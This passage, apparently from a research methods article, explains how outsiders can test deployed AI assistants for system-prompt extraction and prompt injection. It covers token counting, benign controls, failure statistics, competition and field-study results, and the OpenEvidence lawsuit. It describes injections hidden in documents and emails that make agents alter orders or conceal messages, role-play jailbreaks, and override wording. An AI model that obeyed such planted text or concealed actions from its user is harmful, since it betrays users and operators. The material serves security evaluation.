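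Knowing the model's name may not be enough either. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers significantly different from those of Meta's released weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lists fine-tuning, less precise weights and replacement of the model among the possible causes. A low p could result from any of these, not only from a wrong candidate.

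The tester can reduce the problem by running several texts on each plausible model: the candidate, a version with some rules changed, and a prompt written from the shop's public pages. If the candidate comes closest to the live assistant on every model, the choice of model matters less. The live product may also change during the test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) counts system prompt edits among the changes that can happen behind an interface. To check for such changes, the tester can collect some of the live answers again at the end and compare them with the first set using the same permutation test.

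### Counting tokens

Some interfaces report how many input tokens they processed, which gives the tester a check that doesn't depend on behaviour. Suppose the shop's interface reports 1,912 tokens for a message of 12. The remaining 1,900 come from text the tester didn't send. The candidate has 1,640, so

1,912 − 12 − 1,640 = 260

tokens are unexplained. They could be a missing part of the prompt, but they could also be tool definitions, the date, account details or the markers that separate the system prompt from the user's message. To measure the markers, the tester sends the same message to the same model through a developer account, with the candidate as the system prompt. If that interface reports 1,667 tokens, the markers take up 15, and 245 are still unexplained. The definitions of the order and refund tools might account for all of them.

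Model families split text into tokens differently, so the tester must count the candidate's tokens with the target model's tokeniser. The token total reported by the interface can help to identify that tokeniser. Adding a known passage to the message raises the total by roughly the passage's length in tokens, whatever the hidden prompt contains. Repeating this with passages in English, Japanese and program code should rule out some model families.

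A matching token count is weak confirmation because many texts have the same length. Changing £40 to £45, for example, probably wouldn't alter the count. A mismatch can be more informative. If the candidate had 2,300 tokens by the right tokeniser, at least 400 of them could not have been in the input, unless the interface leaves some tokens, such as stored ones, out of its total. Many consumer products don't show a token count.

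### Permission and disclosure

Terms of service may forbid attempts to extract a prompt, or the many automated queries that these tests require. Some operators have gone to court. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI information service for medical professionals, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections to take trade secrets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the alleged trade secrets included the system prompt. OpenEvidence also claimed breach of contract and violations of computer-fraud and copyright law. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025) reports that Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the case, calling it speculative and an attempt to thwart competition.

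OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), it dropped the suit without prejudice, so it can sue again, and planned to pursue the allegations in another suit. OpenEvidence also settled with a third company, Veracity Health, which it had accused of violating its terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that this left one suit open in November 2025.

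The Pathway case therefore ended without a final decision on whether extracting a system prompt amounts to stealing a trade secret. A ruling might not have helped a researcher much, because the allegations also included stolen credentials and building a rival product. Someone who tests the shop's assistant from their own account is in a different position, but could still break the terms of service.

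Researchers have proposed safe harbours, under which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith and follow set rules. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so permission from the shop might not cover the provider whose model the shop rents. The tester should check the provider's terms too.

Under coordinated disclosure, the tester reports a finding privately and waits an agreed time for the operator to fix the problem before publishing. For a candidate prompt, the report should include the full text, the extraction dates and any test results, and ask for a private score. The published version can leave out passages that would help an attacker, such as the internal code for premium customers. If the shop never replies, the tester should publish the text as an unconfirmed candidate.

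## Measuring prompt injection against a prompt nobody outside can read

An outsider can often check whether a prompt injection worked without seeing the system prompt, because a successful injection has an effect they can observe. For example, if an instruction hidden in a product manual makes a kitchenware shop's AI assistant change a delivery address, the new address appears in the customer's account whatever the system prompt contains.

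### Outcomes an outsider can check

The easiest outcome to check is a marker in the reply. The attack tells the assistant to include a random string of eight letters, and a program searches the reply for it. A match shows that the attacker's text influenced the output, but not that it did much harm, because few operators forbid their assistants to write random letters.

A tool call that changes something is better evidence. Suppose the tester orders a kettle, uploads a manual containing an instruction to add a certain word to the order's delivery note, and asks the assistant only to summarise the manual. If the word appears in the note, the assistant has followed an instruction that its user never gave. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in material the model reads, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types it into the conversation. Indirect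 tests suit outsiders because the tester is the user and knows what the user authorised.

A tester can check for disclosure by opening two accounts and putting an invented address containing a random string in one of them. An attack from the other account succeeds if it reveals the string. This exposes no stranger's data, and the shop's published privacy policy presumably rules out such a disclosure regardless of what the hidden prompt contains.

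### Why an attack failed

A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The system prompt may contain a rule against the behaviour, a filter may have caught the input or output, or the model's training may have been enough to prevent the behaviour. Sometimes the attack fails for reasons unrelated to security.

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) describes HouYi, an automated attack on live products, and a pilot study that shows attacks can fail for varied reasons. One application rephrased each message before analysing it, which removed the characters the attack relied on. Others set time limits that a manipulated reply could exceed. An attack on a web-design assistant could succeed once the researchers asked for the answer in the format the application expected. The model had apparently been vulnerable already, but the software had not displayed the result.

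When an attack on a product fails, an outsider who knows which model the product uses can narrow down the cause by running the same attack on that model with no system prompt. If the attack fails again, the model's training may be enough to stop it. If it works on the model alone, something else in the product probably stopped it, but the comparison doesn't show whether that was the system prompt, a filter or a limit in a tool.

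### From stand-ins to the live site

Before sending anything, the tester should write down which outcomes will count as successes and which won't. In HouYi's evaluation, for example, server errors did not count as successes. For the shop, a good rule would be to count an attack as successful only if the exact word appears in the delivery note within a minute, even if a reply claims the note was changed.

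The tester next rehearses on stand-ins that differ from each other, including any reconstructed prompts. Once the attacks work reasonably well, the tester fixes the messages, their order, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. A final run on unused stand-ins gives the rehearsal rate. With the shop's permission, the tester then sends the same messages to the live site with harmless payloads, such as a word in a delivery note instead of a £400 refund.

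The tester runs benign controls between attacks. One control is the same manual without the hidden instruction, which shows how often the outcome occurs anyway. Another is an open request for the outcome. If the assistant writes the eight letters for any customer who asks, getting it to write them is not a breach. Ordinary questions about delivery show whether the site has quietly blocked the tester's account.

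Toyer and colleagues ran a control of this kind when they tried three attacks from their *Tensor Trust* game on three public chatbots. They tried to get the chatbots to tell a joke that they refused to tell when asked plainly, using ten phrasings of the request. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, but the other two did no better than a dummy attack made of irrelevant text. Without the dummy, any success from those two would have looked like transfer from the game.

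Controls matter even more when an ordinary mistake can look like a successful attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections that corrupt industrial documents written by models, for instance by falsifying their contents. It counted 1,953 of 3,000 injected runs (65.1%) as successes, and included 150 runs without an injection. Models also get figures wrong without an injection, so the 65.1% means little without the rate of the same errors in clean runs.

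The report should give the rehearsal rate, the live rate, the control rates and the gap between rehearsal and live. Suppose the shop's tester has 30 frozen attacks. Each runs once against two of the 60 unused stand-ins, and 24 of the 60 runs succeed, or 40%. On the live site all 30 fail, so the gap is 40 percentage points. This could mean that the shop is better defended than the stand-ins, that it uses a different model, or that its assistant can't edit delivery notes.

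### Thirty failures

Thirty failures in a row sound reassuring. If the true success rate of an attempt is p, and attempts are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − p)³⁰. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can try ten times has a good chance at that rate:

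| Attempts, all failed | True rate could be as high as | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |

In an experiment reported in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023), four experts each had ten attempts to extract the prompt of a custom GPT that couldn't run code. The prompt included a popular defensive instruction. Three of the experts failed on all 30 of their attempts, and the fourth succeeded on the ninth.

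The 9.5% limit applies to one hidden prompt. All 30 attempts went to the same shop, so they sample only the randomness in its assistant's replies and the variety of the 30 messages. To generalize to other shops, the tester would need to attack 30 different ones, chosen at random.

The result also applies only to the date of the test. The operator may edit the prompt, add a filter or switch to a new model the next day, and won't tell the outside tester. The tester therefore can't assume the result still holds without running the frozen set again.

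The calculation can be too optimistic even for that prompt and date. Related attacks tend to fail together, so 30 attempts may provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would. If the site blocked the account after the third message, the last 27 attempts failed because of the block and don't measure how well the prompt resists injection.

### Attackers who keep trying

Freezing the attacks makes the comparison fair, but real attackers revise theirs. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the effect of such revision on browser agents. It gave seven agents 1,024 tasks with an injection in each. If the original injection failed, the attacker could revise it, up to 64 attempts in all, until a verifier confirmed that the attack had reached its goal.

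| Agent's model | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

On the fixed injections alone, GPT-5.5 would have ranked as the safest of the four, but Sonnet 5 resisted revised attacks far better. Revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when they only had to change its answer, but on 7.90% when they had to change something in an application. A test that checks only for a marker in the reply could therefore exaggerate the risk to the shop's refunds.

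Some of the increase might come from the number of attempts alone. Repeating an unrevised injection 64 times, with a 0.49% chance of success each time, would succeed on at most about 27% of tasks. GPT-5.5's 65.23% is well above that, so revision clearly helped. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives at most 73%, which is more than the attacker achieved, so we can't tell from these figures whether revision helped or repeated attempts were enough.

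A tester can account for an attacker's persistence by fixing the search procedure instead of the messages. The program that revises the attacks, the maximum number of attempts and the stopping rule stay the same, and each complete search counts as one trial. On a live site, thirty searches of up to 64 attempts each could take 1,920 messages, and the shop would have to agree to that.

### Field studies on live products

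The main HouYi study covered 36 live applications in 2023, all built on models that are now old. The attack used each application's documentation and some sample replies to infer its purpose and formats, then built an injection to fit. The team tried for five outcomes: a leaked prompt, a sorting program, a fixed phrase at the end of the reply, a spam email, and a message persuading users to give their age. They ran each attack five times, checked the results by hand, and called an application vulnerable if they achieved at least one outcome. They found 31 of the 36 applications (86%) vulnerable.

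Repeating the attacks added little information, since in 27 of the 31 applications every outcome the team scored succeeded five times out of five. The choice of outcomes is a bigger concern, because a general chatbot might write a sorting program for anybody who asks. In the pilot study, the plainest form of injection worked on two chatbots in all five tries for two of the three test queries, but whether those responses broke a rule depends on prompts the team couldn't read.

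Ten vendors confirmed that their products were vulnerable. One was Parea, a free service that rewrote users' questions to get better answers from ChatGPT. An attacker could use it for other work at Parea's expense, and the team estimated the possible loss at $259.20 a day. That loss is a clear harm even if the work is harmless in itself, such as writing a sorting program.

Yu and colleagues' main test, also from 2023, covered 216 custom GPTs. They allowed three attempts and counted a success if they obtained the information they wanted. They extracted prompts from 210 GPTs (97.2%) and files from all 24 they tried. The test measured only disclosure, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could make a custom GPT take a forbidden action. Because they tried to extract files from only 24 GPTs, the true success rate for files could be as low as 88%.

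Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14,904 custom GPTs in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, the source of the leakage rate cited earlier. They sent set prompts for seven types of attack and recorded each result as 1 or 0. A role-play request for instructions on making explosives succeeded on 96.51% of the GPTs. Their counts across nine product categories total 4,486 successes among about 4,650 GPTs, which gives exactly this percentage. The 96.51% rate therefore seems to be based on about a third of the sample. They say they considered only 200 GPTs in each of two categories.

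A larger sample wouldn't clarify what these successes mean. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to give instructions for explosives, whatever the operator's prompt contains, so getting them is a jailbreak, an attack on the model's own safety training. Ogundoyin and colleagues sent the same prompts to eight of OpenAI's own models and found that these were also vulnerable to role-play, though generally more secure than the custom GPTs. This comparison works as a control, because if an attack succeeds on the underlying model, its success on a custom GPT doesn't show that it overrode anything the operator wrote.

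### Competitions with known rules

Competition organisers can write the rules themselves, so they know what is forbidden. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated products, such as a shopping agent asked to buy a gun for a user identified as 14. Automated judges scored the entries, and experts from government AI institutes could review appeals.

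Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and broke a policy more than 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. The paper's overall success rate is 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. On that measure, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The shop therefore has a reason to test documents and reviews as well as customers' messages.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, limited to indirect attacks, with 13 models and 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program detected the forbidden tool call and a judging model found that the final reply concealed the attack from the user. In one scenario, an injected email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

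The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. Participants could see a reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The overall success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt, but four times as high, 12.8%, per submission.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. An outsider attacking the shop would know less. But many participants were beginners and the rates count each attempt separately, so a skilled attacker who keeps trying could do much better than 8.5%.

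| Study | Targets | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* | 36 live applications | at least one of five outcomes | 86% of applications |
| Yu and colleagues | 216 live custom GPTs | prompt extracted within three attempts | 97.2% of GPTs |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | apparently about 4,650 live custom GPTs | prohibited reply to a role-play request | 96.5% of GPTs |
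| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 44 simulated products | policy violation | 12.7% of sessions |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 41 simulated scenarios | usually a forbidden action that stays concealed | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |

The lower rates in the competitions don't mean that security improved between 2023 and 2026. A product with a 5% success rate per attempt would probably count as vulnerable under HouYi's criterion, because 25 attempts would produce at least one success 72% of the time.

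The competition results suggest that if the tester doesn't know which model the shop uses, rehearsing on a robust one is safer. In the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. But Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, but on no closed model.

Model developers also run injection tests. Dziemian and colleagues mention Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan AI, and cite Anthropic on Shade's use in evaluating frontier models. Developers can't test prompts that their customers haven't yet written, so for the shop, these are also stand-in tests.

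### Changing only the system prompt

How much an outsider loses by not knowing the prompt depends on how much the prompt affects attacks. The way to find out is to keep the model and the attacks the same and change only the prompt. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) did this with jailbreaks on Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model from 2023, using two models as judges:

| System prompt | Success rate according to GPT-4 | According to Llama Guard |
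|---|---|---|
| Stresses safety | 51% | 74% |
| Stresses helpfulness | 82% | 93% |
| None | 92% | 95% |

The prompt that stressed safety lowered the success rate by 41 points according to one judge and by 21 according to the other, so an error in judging can be as large as the effect of a prompt. The prompt also made the model refuse some harmless questions, which a tester would miss without including such questions as controls.

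*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses the same design on a larger scale. It tested a newer small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 system prompts of the kinds operators write, using 2,622 attacks against each version. The shop's tester could do the same with the 60 stand-ins and report the spread of the success rates. If the rates all lie between 35% and 45%, the hidden prompt probably has little effect on them. If they range from 0% to 90%, the average poorly predicts the rate for any single shop.

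The hidden prompt may also change the effect of the tester's own wording. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied the system prompt and the user's message separately and measured recall, the share of relevant cases that a model catches. Adding a security theme to the user's message raised recall on Gemini 3 Flash from 52.8% to 67.4% when the system prompt was neutral, but lowered it from 98.5% to 85.7% when the system prompt was about security. Recall is not an injection success rate, but an attack phrase that helps on most stand-ins could similarly make an attack on the shop less likely to succeed.

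These experiments need repeated runs of the same set-up. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) compared attack success rates from identical prompt configurations and found statistically significant differences in all but one of its illustrated examples. Without repeats, a researcher could mistake such a difference for the effect of a changed prompt.

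### Whether an extracted prompt helps the attacker

Li and colleagues' adversarial utility, introduced earlier, connects extraction with injection:

adversarial utility = ASR(with the extracted prompt) − ASR(without it)

An outsider can measure the attack success rate (ASR) on a live product without seeing the true prompt. A high ASR shows that the extracted text is useful to an attacker, whether or not it is accurate.

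Li and colleagues measured it on their 150 chatbot prompts. The injection succeeded if the chatbot replied with a fixed sentence, which it did in 13.33% of cases without an extracted prompt. With the texts from each extraction method, the results were:

| Extraction method | Success rate | Adversarial utility (points) |
|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | 40.67% | 27.3 |
| PRSA | 52.67% | 39.3 |
| Direct request | 54.00% | 40.7 |
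| RememberTheStart | 66.67% | 53.3 |
| T-GPS | 70.67% | 57.3 |
| ExtraHerO | 76.67% | 63.3 |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.0% improvement for chatbots, which is ExtraHerO's lead over T-GPS, not its adversarial utility. The text also gives the smallest gain from any method as 6.67%, which doesn't match the 27.3 points in the table.

These gains probably overstate the value of the extracted prompts, because the injection's wording changed too. The injection without an extracted prompt orders the chatbot to disregard its instructions, while the injection with an extracted prompt politely asks it to say the sentence to show that it has received the text that follows. A chatbot might well comply with the polite request even if it would refuse the order, and few operators would object to that.

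Other studies confirm that wording can have large effects. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) hid instructions in scientific papers to get better reviews from a model. Wording mattered more than where the instruction was placed or how often it appeared. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of knowledge from that of wording. Its injection succeeded in 12.69% of cases when it addressed the model and the user in general terms. Using their correct names raised the rate by 4.1%, and using a wrong name lowered it to 11.1%. Accurate knowledge helped, but the gain was much smaller than those in the table.

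As a control, Li and colleagues could shuffle their 150 extracted texts, so that each chatbot receives the same polite wording with a text that belongs to a different chatbot. The length, style and extraction method would stay the same on average. The part of the gain that depends on having the right prompt is then

prompt-specific utility = ASR(own extracted prompt) − ASR(another product's extracted prompt)

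Suppose the shuffled texts succeed in 60% of cases and the matching ones in 77%. Of the 64-point gain over 13%, 47 points would come from the new wording or from adding any system prompt, and 17 from using the matching one. For the shop, the tester should take the other text from a similar shop, since a travel assistant's prompt might do badly just because it is off topic.

The control would be even more informative for agents that operate a screen, because it is clearer why an extracted prompt would help an attack on them. Li and colleagues took the role of a website owner trying to stop visitors' agents from finishing their tasks. They used a model to read the extracted prompt and pick out an action that would end the task, then put text on the web page instructing the agent to take that action. Without an extracted prompt, they could only instruct the agent to finish at once.

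Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 30.5% across six agents. If they calculated it the same way as the chatbot figure, this is ExtraHerO's lead over other methods, not the gain over having no prompt. The attack did less well on BrowserUse, though they note that its leaked instructions included a tool for opening tabs, which an attacker could use to send the agent to another page. If the page were written using another agent's prompt, it would name actions that the target may not have. If the attack still worked as often, the agent would be obeying the command to stop, and the extracted tool names would have contributed nothing.
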